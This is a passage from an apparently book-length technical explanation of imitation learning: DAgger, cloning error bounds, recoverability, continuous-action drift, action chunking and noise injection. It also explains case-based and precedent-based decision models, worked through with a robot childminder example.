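| 50 | 25 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 28.7 | 1 |

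At T = 100 the bound is useless, because the total cost of 100 decisions can't exceed 100 anyway. The last two columns differ only because of where the engineer measures the error rate. Testing a clone on stored demonstrations gives its error rate in situations the expert encountered, and the engineer can't tell from that rate alone which column applies.

### DAgger line by line

An obvious remedy is to collect labels in the situations that the agent reaches. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed doing this one step at a time. The engineer trains a policy for the first decision, runs it, labels the situations it leads to, trains a separate policy for the second decision, and so on. This takes T separate policies, which is impractical for long runs. DAgger trains a single policy, in N rounds:

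1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step the expert acts with probability βᵢ and the learner acts otherwise.
3. Run πᵢ for T steps, one or more times, and record every situation it visits.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
5. Add these labelled situations to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on everything in D.
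7. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The office expert handles the email on the first day, and the assistant handles it from then on. Each evening the expert writes down what they would have done with each message the assistant received. If the assistant quoted the wrong invoice number on Tuesday and the client sent a mocking reply, the expert labels that reply on Tuesday night. Ross and colleagues found that this version often performed best.

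Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the situations from all N rounds. Ross and colleagues prove that, once N is roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies trained in these rounds has an error rate, in the situations it encounters itself, of at most ε_N plus a term of order 1/T.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy and then finds out how often that policy errs in the situations it reached. Retraining on all the data so far is a "no-regret" strategy, which means the learner's average error over the rounds approaches ε_N. The error in the best round is no higher than this average, so at least one of the policies must have an error rate close to ε_N in the situations it reaches itself.

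The theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss function, which has a single, well-defined lowest point. Neural networks generally don't meet the second condition. With a fixed number of runs per round, the number of rounds needed grows with T² in the version that Ross and colleagues prove. The guarantee also depends on ε_N being small. If no single policy can match the expert on both routine threads and the muddles the assistant creates, extra rounds won't help.

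### Recoverability

A low error rate on the agent's own situations limits the number of mistakes, but some mistakes cost far more than others. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now the error rate on the agent's own situations, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof compares runs that differ in when the expert takes over. For example, the agent makes the first ten decisions in one run and the first eleven in another, and the expert makes the rest. These runs can differ only if the agent's eleventh action differs from the expert's, and that difference adds at most u. Adding up the T comparisons between no agent decisions and T agent decisions gives a bound of uTε.

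Suppose the worst thing the assistant can do is quote a wrong invoice number, which the expert could repair at a cost of 2. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the extra cost is at most 1. If the assistant can also delete the only copy of the firm's records, after which every remaining decision costs 1 even with the expert in charge, then u can be as high as 50 and the bound returns to 25. Because u depends on the worst wrong action available in any situation the agent reaches, one irreversible option is enough to remove the advantage over cloning. The theorem is a reason to remove irreversible actions, or require permission for them, before relying on corrections.

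### The racing and Mario experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, the learner drove a kart around a track floating in space, setting the steering five times a second from a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A person supplied the steering labels. Each method trained for 20 one-lap rounds, with about 1,000 labelled images per lap.

Cloning the person's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were so similar that they contained little about how to return from the edge of the track. With SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the agent still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

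In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only features of the screen. Cloning reached a plateau here too, because the expert always jumped well before an obstacle and so the demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one. When the clone ended up there, it often stayed stuck. With DAgger, the learner got stuck in early rounds, received labels for those situations and learned to jump free. It travelled further than learners trained with SMILe or SEARN, another iterative method.

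Both results fit the theory, and the Mario example shows drift clearly. But in both games, failure during training is harmless and easy to recover from, since the kart returns to the track and Mario starts again. The planning program could also label any number of odd situations. Engineers have since tried the method on robots and language agents, where failure is generally not so harmless and labels are generally not unlimited.

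### Cloning with logarithmic loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning's disadvantage on long tasks, which these proofs made look fundamental, came in large part from how earlier researchers had analysed it. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same −ln π(a | s) that the office assistant minimised on its three labelled emails.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the set Π of candidate policies includes the expert's. Let R be the largest total reward a run can earn and n the number of demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

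8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of candidates. The horizon T does not appear. If a run earns a single reward of at most 1, say for solving a problem, R is 1 and a longer run makes no difference to the bound. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

For example, with a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 14% of R, whether the run has 50 steps or 500. A neural network has infinitely many settings, so Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with other measures of complexity.

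This doesn't contradict the T²ε bound, which holds for a given ε. The old argument combined the bound with a pessimistic estimate of ε, and the worst cases of the two can't occur together. Suppose n demonstrations are enough to ensure that the clone departs from the expert in at most 2% of 50-step runs. If each bad run contains a single slip, the error rate per step, ε, is 0.0004 and T²ε is 1. If the clone is wrong at every step of a bad run, ε is 0.02 and T²ε is 50. But only 2% of runs go wrong, and each adds at most 50 to the loss, so the average extra loss is still at most 1.

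Foster and colleagues therefore count bad runs instead of bad steps. The logarithmic loss suits this approach because logarithms turn products into sums. Adding −ln π(a | s) over a run gives −ln of the probability the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising this sum is a standard way to fit a distribution over whole runs, and the error of the fit falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are.

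The result also holds only if the policy shares parameters across steps, as nearly all neural policies do. If the engineer trains a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with T and the quadratic growth returns. DAgger can help in that case. If the expert acts partly at random and each step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed to get close to the expert can also grow with T², even with shared parameters.

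### When interaction helps

Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any n and T, there is a task with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies where every method does worse than the expert by at least a constant times T/n. The bound applies even to methods that can ask the expert what to do in the situations they reach, and it holds even though mistakes in the task are easy to recover from. Without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no interactive method can improve on cloning in every task.

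It can still help with particular tasks, and they prove this with three examples.

In one example, each run has two decisions. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, and the second action can repair whatever the first one did. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, but DAgger can skip it and learn the repair. A similar case in an office would be an expert whose greetings vary with mood but whose follow-up messages are simple.

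In another case, the expert never visits a situation where its answer would reveal the whole policy. A learner that goes there on purpose needs only a few runs to learn the policy. DAgger does no better than cloning because it doesn't direct the learner to such situations.

In the remaining example, the expert states how much reward each available action would lead to if the expert took over afterwards, rather than naming the right action. This is close to an approval label, or to the overseer's forecast in MONA. Foster and colleagues prove that such scores can reduce the number of runs needed by an arbitrarily large factor, but only if the expert gives them for situations the learner has reached, rather than attaching them to recorded demonstrations. The advantage appears when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but the value of each action is easy to learn.

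Foster and colleagues call the task with the easy repair and the task with the revealing situation somewhat contrived. They expect interaction to help in practice, but think current theory is too coarse to predict when.

### Tests at different horizons

Foster and colleagues' bound does not contain T. To test this, they trained clones on runs of different lengths in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots at enemies. The experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same design as its expert but started from random settings. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every horizon. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the clones' shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. The improvement may be because longer runs also contain more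 labelled steps.

Two other tasks gave less favourable results. In one, a small language model had to close open brackets in the right order, and the clones did worse as the sequences got longer. In the other, a car had to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal, and performance fell slightly with distance. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the tasks getting harder, since the experts' networks also had to become more complex. This fits their theorem, in which a more complex set of policies raises the bound. But an engineer with a long real task often can't tell in advance whether it resembles Walker2d or the bracket task.

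The experiments also don't show that the logarithmic loss was responsible for the results, because clones trained with squared error did about as well on Walker2d and the car task. All the clones could in principle match their experts exactly, but an agent copying a person often can't, because the person may know things the agent can't see, such as what a client said on the phone that morning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a bound for experts whose actions depend on such hidden factors, and it again grows with T². This is an upper bound, so the actual losses may grow more slowly.

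### Experts who make occasional slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that interaction can still have a large advantage even when the agent has the same information as the expert. In its setting, the expert usually acts well but slips with probability η at each step. The learner sees only this noisy expert, but has to do nearly as well as the expert would without the slips.

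With recorded demonstrations alone, the number of runs the learner needs can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᵀ⁺², where η is the chance that the expert slips at each step and T is the number of steps. For η = 0.1, this factor is about 240 at T = 50 and about 46,000 at T = 100. It grows this fast because few recordings show a long task going well from start to finish. An expert who slips at one step in ten completes 50 steps without a slip in only about one run in 200. In the other runs, the slips lead to situations that a careful expert would not have reached.

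If the learner can act for itself and ask the noisy expert about each situation it reaches, the number of runs it needs grows at most with T². Doubling the horizon T from 50 to 100 then multiplies that number by 4 instead of nearly 200. The expert's mistakes still make some labels wrong, but they no longer determine which situations get labelled.

These figures assume that the learner knows how often the expert slips and in what way. Sriraman and colleagues also study the more realistic case where the learner doesn't know this, but the expert would, without slips, always act the same way in the same situation. If the right action is still more common than any single wrong one, the number of runs needn't depend on T. This condition suits a manager who makes careless mistakes at random, but it fails for one who approves most deletion requests out of habit, because then the most common label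 is wrong.

The experiments used on-policy distillation, in which a student language model writes its own answers and a teacher model provides a training signal at each step. One task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, with a teacher that was either uncorrupted or corrupted 20% of the time. The other was GSM-8K, a set of school math problems, with a teacher that chose words either normally or much more randomly. The method suggested by the theory did about as well as cloning and standard distillation with the good teachers, and much better than both with the noisy ones.

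### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The proofs by Ross and Bagnell and by Foster and colleagues rely on a high chance that the agent matches the expert exactly. That makes sense when the agent chooses from a list, such as reply, forward or delete, but an agent that sets a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly, so the proofs don't apply to it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a curve from n exact samples, where the average distance from the curve can fall to about 1/n while the chance of matching it exactly stays at zero.

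Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the growth can then be exponential even in stable systems, where the effect of any push fades exponentially fast, both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. The expert's policy is smooth and has no randomness. They construct a family of such systems where a learner can get its error on the expert's situations down to some small ε, but its error when it acts is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 11 at T = 50 and about 17,000 at T = 200. If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor can be 2ᵀ.

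In the stable case, the result covers every method that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth policy, with at most some random noise whose distribution is the same in every situation. In the unstable case, it covers every kind of policy.

The proof centres on two systems that the learner can't distinguish from the demonstrations. Each can be thought of as a vehicle that can be off course forwards or sideways. The expert's recorded runs contain only forward errors and look the same in both systems. To match those runs, the learner has to apply a correction that also cancels a coupling between the two directions. In one of the systems, that coupling kept sideways errors under control.

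For one setting of the construction, once the coupling has gone, each step multiplies a sideways error by 1.5 + a in the first system and by −0.875 + a in the second, where a is the learner's own reaction to the error. The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so a must be between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. No value of a works for both, and the labels don't show which system the learner is in. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of the error by 1.1875 per step in either system. An error of one millimetre grows to about 3 centimetres after 20 steps and more than 5 metres after 50.

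Each expert knows which system it is in and removes a sideways error in one step. The learner could do the same if it knew how the system worked, so the theorem depends on the learner having only the recordings.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained clones on a system of this type, the clones' errors on held-out expert data fell during training while their errors in use rose, so choosing the policy with the lowest held-out error would have been a mistake. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies because the system was stable and random errors didn't build on each other.

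This is a worst case, and many continuous tasks are less severe. For example, in Walker2d, the clones that Foster and colleagues trained did not get worse over 500 steps. The theorem shows that stability and a sensible expert aren't enough to rule out disaster, but it doesn't estimate how often real robots encounter systems where this happens.

Engineers sometimes round continuous actions to a fixed list, which makes exact agreement with the expert possible again but adds a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that a learner with only rounded demonstrations can't in general get its error below the order of T, the task length, times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. This holds even in systems that meet a stability condition, so a longer task needs finer rounding.

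### Several actions at once, and a disturbed expert

Two common practices in robotics prevent errors from growing exponentially. One is to train a policy to predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out the whole sequence before taking another observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps. In a stable system, errors fade if the policy doesn't react to them, but they grow when it reacts wrongly to a small error and creates a larger one. The policy doesn't react to errors while it carries out a chunk, so earlier errors have time to fade.

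Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks the total error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on T. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the numbers that describe the system's stability, so short chunks can be enough. The proof requires the system to be stable when nobody steers it, and the learned policy to be stable in the learner's implicit model of the system, which needn't be accurate.

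On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, success rates rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out only its first action did not bring the same benefit. Chunking suits the arm because a low-level controller steadies it between commands. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

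For systems that are unstable without the expert, changing the policy isn't enough, and the engineer has to change the data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around their usual path. Zhang and colleagues give a practical way of achieving something similar:

1. Record some of the expert's runs as usual. The theorem uses half.
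2. In the other runs, add a small random disturbance to each action before the machine carries it out.
3. Label each situation with the action the expert intended, without the disturbance.
4. Train one policy on all the runs.

The random disturbances push the machine off course, and the labels show how the expert brings it back. Pomerleau asked for such examples of recovery in 1988. The disturbances grow most in the directions where the learner's own errors would grow most, so the data give the most information where the learner needs it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the total error then grows at most in proportion to T, provided the system and the policies are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances.

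On HalfCheetah this method did about as well as DAgger, although the engineer collected all the data before training and the expert never saw the learner act. Using the disturbed action as the label, instead of the intended one, had catastrophic results at high noise levels. The undisturbed runs are necessary because disturbed runs drift away from the path the agent should normally follow.

Adding small disturbances while the expert demonstrates the task takes less effort than DAgger as a remedy for drift if the learner stays close to the expert, since the disturbances then cover the mistakes it is likely to make. The method is less suitable where disturbances do real damage. For example, few firms would put random errors into emails to clients to see how an expert handles them, though they could do so in practice threads.

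### The assumptions behind the guarantees

All these theorems assume that the agent acts in the same world that produced its training data. The agent may meet new situations, but the right action in each situation stays the same, and so do the rules that determine which situation follows an action. The assumption holds even for the pair of systems that Simchowitz and colleagues use. The learner doesn't know which of the two it is in, but it is tested in the one where the expert gave the demonstrations.

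This assumption does not hold when the assistant moves to a company facing a lawsuit. Even if ε was zero at the first company, the bound implies nothing about how the assistant will handle deletion requests at the second.

The theorems also assume that the expert has an answer for every situation the agent reaches. DAgger relies on this when the expert labels each recorded situation. When five managers disagree about the overcharged client, the mathematics can treat them as one expert who acts at random. If three of the five would tell the client, an agent that tells the client 60% of the time copies this expert perfectly and has no error to reduce, even though nobody has decided that this is the right way to handle the case. The theory of noisy experts doesn't help either, since it assumes that a correct answer exists and the expert sometimes gets it wrong. The guarantees therefore cover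 drift, but not changed settings or unsettled cases.

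## Formal models of deciding by resemblance to settled cases

A cloned policy doesn't keep its training examples, so nobody can point to the example behind a particular decision. An agent can instead store the labelled cases and compare each new situation with them. Statisticians, economists and researchers in AI and law have each worked out how this comparison could produce a decision.

### A robot childminder and five settled cases

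In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed a robot childminder that would reason from people's past decisions as a court reasons from precedent. Thölke (2024) reports in *Towards a generalized Reason Model* that such a system would collect cases by watching people or extracting facts from documents, then work out what those cases require in new situations. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) describes a body of norms that grows case by case.

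Suppose such a robot has watched, on five days, how two parents answer the same request to go to the playground. The last column scores how the evening turned out, where 0 means neither good nor bad.

| Day | In favour | Against | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Adult going too | Nearly dark | Allow | 2 |
| Tuesday | Homework done | Cough | Refuse | 5 |
| Wednesday | Homework done | Nearly dark | Refuse | −3 |
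| Thursday | Adult going too, homework done | Nearly dark, cough | Refuse | 4 |
| Friday | Adult going too, homework done | Nothing | Allow | 6 |

At the weekend the robot has to decide on its own. On both days an adult is going and the homework is done, but on Saturday it is nearly dark, and on Sunday the child has a cough.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule finds the k labelled cases most similar to the new one and takes their majority decision. The engineer has to choose k and a similarity measure. A simple measure gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features on which two cases differ. A smaller total means the cases are more alike.

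Suppose k is 3, the adult's presence has a weight of 2, and everything else has a weight of 1. The table shows the distances from Saturday under these weights, and the distances if the engineer raises the weight of homework to 3.

| Case | Differs from Saturday in | Distance, homework weight 1 | Distance, homework weight 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Homework | 1 | 3 | Allow |
| Tuesday | Adult, darkness, cough | 4 | 4 | Refuse |
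| Wednesday | Adult | 2 | 2 | Refuse |
| Thursday | Cough | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| Friday | Darkness | 1 | 1 | Allow |

With the original weights, the nearest cases are Monday, Thursday and Friday, and the robot allows the trip by two votes to one. With the heavier weight on homework, Wednesday replaces Monday and the robot refuses by two to one. An engineer who gives homework more weight because it matters more has therefore made the robot refuse a child who has done it. This happens because the distance includes the difference in homework between Monday and Saturday, but not whether that difference counts in the child's favour.

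Weights matter here because there are so few cases. The four features can combine in only 16 ways, and if the parents had ruled on all 16, the nearest case would always be an exact match, whatever the weights. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a general result of this kind for the rule that copies the label of the single nearest case, when there are two possible decisions. As the number of labelled cases grows without limit, the rule's error rate is at most 2e(1 − e), where e is the lowest error rate any rule could achieve with the same features. If e is 10%, the error rate is at most 18%. With that many cases, the nearest one is practically identical to the new one, so its label is effectively another judgment of the same situation.

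The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the stored ones, so it doesn't cover a changed setting. Adding more cases can't make up for a feature the engineer left out. The rule returns a verdict however distant the nearest case is, unless the engineer adds a cut-off.

### Case-based decision theory

Economists usually model a choice under uncertainty by listing the possible states of the world and giving each a probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a model without either. The decision maker remembers past problems, the act chosen in each and the result. The value of act a in a new problem p is

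U(a) = Σ s(p, q)·u(r),

where the sum covers only those remembered cases in which the decision maker took a. Here q is the past problem, s(p, q) its similarity to the present one, and u(r) the value of the result.

To apply this to Saturday, let similarity be 1/(1 + distance), using the original weights. Monday and Friday, when the parents allowed the trip, each have a similarity of 0.5, so allowing is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, when they refused, have similarities of 0.2, 0.33 and 0.5, so refusing is worth 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, and the robot allows the trip.

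Suppose that the child sprained an ankle on Monday, and the result was −8 instead of 2. The value of allowing falls to −1 and the robot refuses on Saturday, although Monday's decision was just as reasonable. Under this theory, outcomes influence decisions in the way Aiyer and colleagues found in human judges. An engineer could avoid this by replacing each result with an approval label from the parents.

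Because the formula is a sum rather than an average, it also favours acts with a long record. Ten results of 1 at similarity 0.5 add up to 5, while a single result of 8 at the same similarity contributes only 4.

An act that nobody has tried has no cases to add up, so its value is 0. On Saturday the robot could send the child to play in the garden, but it won't, because allowing the trip is worth 4. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the zero point the aspiration level. In *Case-Based Optimization*, they explain that a decision maker who has found acts that reach this level doesn't experiment with others, even if the same problem keeps coming up. They concede that this looks naive and short-sighted in a stable environment, and propose that the aspiration level should change with experience. If the parents came to expect a result of 5, every result in the table would count for 5 less. Allowing would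 then be worth −1 and refusing about −3.2, so the robot would try something new.

But it would have no basis for choosing what to try, because it would value both the garden and letting the child cycle alone to the lake at 0. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) described the default of zero as "not very plausible" in such cases. Their example is a house buyer who has lived in one neighbourhood before. The original theory makes her no more likely to buy a different house there than one in a district she has never seen.

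They fix this by measuring similarity between pairs of problem and act, s((p, a), (q, b)), so that results of one act can count towards another. For example, driving on the left in New York may resemble driving on the right in London. If playing in the garden on Saturday has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the permitted trips and 0 to the refusals, its value is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. The lake stays at 0 if it resembles nothing in memory. The robot can now rank acts it has never tried, but somebody has to supply many more similarities, including those between acts.

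### Forced and open decisions

Researchers in AI and law describe a case by its factors, which are facts that count for one side or the other. The simplest version of their approach is the result model. As Morello and Ciabattoni explain in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, a past decision binds a new one only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Suppose the parents allowed a past request X. The robot must then allow a new request Y if

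- Y has every factor in favour that X had, and
- Y has no factor against that X lacked.

For a past refusal, the two sides change places. No weights are necessary, because the model never trades one factor off against another.

Monday's decision forces the parents to allow the trip on Saturday. They allowed it on Monday, when an adult was going and darkness was falling. Both facts hold again on Saturday, and the homework is also done, so the case for going is stronger. The heavier weight on homework, which led the nearest-neighbour rule to refuse, can't arise here.

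Sunday's decision is open. Monday's permission doesn't settle it, because the child had no cough on Monday. Thursday's refusal doesn't settle it, because on Thursday it was also nearly dark, which made the case against going stronger than it is on Sunday. Of the 16 possible combinations of factors, the five decisions require the robot to allow four and refuse eight. The remaining four are open, and the robot could take those to the parents.

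Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon (2012) developed a fuller version, the reason model, in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*. In this model, the decision maker also states which factors justified the decision. The stated reason outranks every combination of opposing factors present in that case, so it can settle cases that the verdict alone leaves undecided. If the parents say they refused on Thursday because of the cough, a cough outranks an adult and finished homework together, and the robot must refuse on Sunday too. If they say it was the cough and the darkness combined, the earlier cases don't settle what the robot must do on Sunday. They can't give darkness alone as the reason, because on Monday they ranked the adult's presence above darkness.

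### When precedents conflict

Suppose the child's grandmother babysits one evening and refuses a request exactly like Monday's. The original reason model requires each new decision to leave the set of cases consistent, which is impossible once the set contains a contradiction. Thölke considers such conflicts very likely for a childminder that learns from several families.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studied a repair suggested by Horty, under which a decision must not add new inconsistency. If Monday's request comes up again, the robot may allow or refuse it, because past decisions already conflict over whether an adult's presence outweighs darkness. It must still allow Saturday's request, because refusing would rank darkness above an adult's presence and finished homework together, which no past decision has done. Canavotto proves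 that at least one decision is always permissible and that the robot never faces contradictory orders.

Canavotto also found a shortcut for checking decisions. With 20 factors on each side, there are about a trillion pairs of opposing reasons to compare, but the shortcut takes at most 300 comparisons when there are 100 past cases decided each way.

Morello and Ciabattoni describe three policies for when applicable precedents conflict. The agent can abstain, take a majority vote of the precedents, or weight each precedent by how often other decisions in the data have agreed with it. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) instead uses the rank of the court and the date of the decision. In its model, a case is not binding if a court with the power to overrule it has done so, or if the court that decided it didn't know of a precedent it had to follow. If the parents outrank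 the grandmother and she didn't know about Monday's decision, her refusal would not bind the robot.

The right policy depends on why the precedents conflict. Morello and Ciabattoni found one cause in a set of American court cases about police searches of cars for drugs. The factor "vehicle contents suggest drugs" covered a strong smell of marijuana in some cases and a faint one in others. A majority vote would hide this problem, and splitting the factor in two would probably solve it. They also mention that the same judge may decide a borderline case differently on different days, and that judges' values may differ. Voting is a sensible way to average out one judge's inconsistency. If values differ, for example because the grandmother thinks children should be indoors at dusk, a vote or a ranking settles whose view the robot follows but gives her no reason to change hers.

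### The objection from Goodman and Sunstein

Each of these models compares cases by features that someone chose beforehand. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity means little until someone has made such a choice. If membership in any group counts as a shared property, every pair of things is equally alike. For example, among the six requests from Monday to Saturday, any two belong together to 2⁴ = 16 groups, because each of the other four requests can be in the group or out of it. Saturday's request is therefore as similar to Tuesday's as to Monday's.

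People avoid this result by caring about some properties more than others, and what they care about varies. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in "On Analogical Reasoning" (1993) that a judge who treats two cases as alike relies on a principle that explains why their shared features matter. In a 2001 essay, he concluded that computers could not reason by analogy because they couldn't identify such a principle, but he presented this as a limit of the technology of the time, not a permanent one. Language models can now propose principles when asked, so his conclusion is out of date, but they still have to choose among principles that fit the same cases.

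The precedent model avoids choosing weights, but the objection applies to its list of factors. Suppose the adult on Monday was an old family friend and the adult on Saturday is a stranger. If "adult going too" is a single factor, the robot must allow Saturday's trip. If the parents divide it into "trusted adult" and "unknown adult", Monday's decision no longer requires the robot to allow the trip. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent, and the robot can't work out from the five decisions whether to make the distinction.

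The model also assumes that each factor always favours the same side. As Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) note in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, some philosophers hold that a fact can count for an act in one context and against it in another. Darkness, for example, is a reason against going to the playground but for going to see fireworks.

### Learning what counts from past decisions

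One answer to Goodman is to infer the relevant respects from people's judgements. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) shows that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, an observer can derive both the similarities and the values of results from them. In the simpler version from 1997, the values are already known. The observer keeps the remembered problems and acts fixed, imagines different results and asks which act the person would then prefer. In the Saturday example, the parents would switch from allowing to refusing once Monday's result fell below −2. From enough of these tipping points, the observer can work out how much each case counts. The method describes a similarity judgement that the parents already make, so it can't help where they have no stable preference.

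Alcaraz and colleagues instead learn the weights of reasons from verdicts. In their model, each reason counts for or against an act. An act is required if the reasons for it outweigh those against, forbidden if they weigh less, and optional if the two sides balance. A genetic algorithm starts with many candidate sets of weights, scores each by how well it reproduces the known verdicts, and repeatedly varies and combines the best ones.

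Weights of 3 for the adult, 1 for homework, 2 for darkness and 3 for the cough reproduce all five of the parents' decisions. On Sunday the reasons for going then weigh 4 and the cough 3, so the robot should allow the trip. If the cough weighs 5 instead, the weights still reproduce all five decisions, but the robot should refuse. On Saturday the robot should allow the trip under any positive weights that fit the parents' decisions, because Monday's decision requires the adult to outweigh darkness and homework adds to the case for going. Learning from past decisions therefore settles Saturday's case but leaves Sunday's to the algorithm's built-in preferences, as Yudkowsky argued of labelled examples in general. Programs that extend a few labels to many similar cases depend on learned features in the same way.

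### Experts and principles

Another answer is to have experts name the factors. Alcaraz and colleagues describe an early example, GenEth, built by Michael and Susan Anderson. Experts in a field list its ethically relevant features and give the correct action in a set of dilemmas. A program then derives principles about which features take priority. The website Machine Ethics describes a similar procedure that starts from cases on which people generally agree, identifies the relevant features and duties, and looks for a principle that balances the duties when they conflict.

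Such a list makes the robot's decisions easy to inspect, but it can fail without warning in a changed setting. Suppose the family moves to a town where the playground is on the bank of a fast river. None of the four factors covers water, so a request like Saturday's looks the same as before and the robot must allow it. The precedent model leaves a case open only when the listed factors capture what is new about it, so an unlisted danger can result in a forced decision where the case ought to be open.

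The robot might be able to work out how to treat a river from the principles behind the parents' decisions. Principles are harder to identify than factors, because several usually fit. "A sick child stays in, and a healthy one may go if an adult goes" matches all five of the parents' decisions. So does "An adult makes one risk acceptable, but not two". On Sunday, the robot should refuse under the first principle and allow the trip under the second.

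Courts face the same difficulty. Caputo cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's discussion of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case about a woman who suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital after a road accident. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene. The judges had to decide whether the difference in time and place mattered, and according to Dworkin, several answers were compatible with the precedents. He thought a judge should choose the principle that fits the past decisions and best justifies them. Sunstein thought judges could often agree on a result and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about deeper theory.

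*Alignment as Jurisprudence* connects these theories to ways of training AI. Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model against a written list of principles, and Sunstein's with alignment by stored cases. He argues that past decisions guide a judge much as training data guide a model, and that both need values to decide open cases. He recommends using rules and cases more closely together, so that each helps to specify the other. The childminder example supports this, since one stated reason for Thursday's refusal was enough to settle Sunday's case.

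The comparison is less convincing as an account of how trained networks work. A judge can name the precedent that bound the decision and must sometimes follow one that seems wrong, whereas a network combines thousands of examples, none of which binds it. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) tested part of the comparison by treating training data as legal cases and writing software to compute what those cases would require. The precedent model suited some of their datasets much better than others. Systems that retrieve individual cases before deciding, including some built on language models, come closer to what a judge does.

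A judge also has authority to settle an open case, and gives reasons that later courts can use. A childminder robot has that authority only if the parents grant it. If it picks one of the two principles for Sunday and stores its own choice as a precedent, that choice will bind later decisions as firmly as anything the parents decided.

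## Experiments with robots and software agents that act over many steps

Engineers learn how trained robots and software agents handle new situations mainly by running them. Most of their tests concern drift, and fewer deliberately change the setting. Unsettled cases rarely come up because the tasks have agreed results, such as a plug in its socket or a program that passes its tests.

### Taking over from the learner

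DAgger is awkward for a human driver. In the version that mixes expert and learner, a weighted coin toss decides at each step whose steering command the car carries out. Drivers turn the wheel and often nothing happens, so the steering seems to lag and they begin to overcorrect. Their labels then no longer show how they would normally drive. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, proposed a "human-gated" version that gives the expert uninterrupted control when it matters:

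1. Train a first policy by cloning.
2. Let the learner drive while the expert watches.
3. When the expert thinks the car is in danger, the expert takes over and steers it back to safety. Record labels only during these stretches.
4. The expert hands control back and the run continues.
5. After a batch of runs, retrain the policy on all the labels so far.

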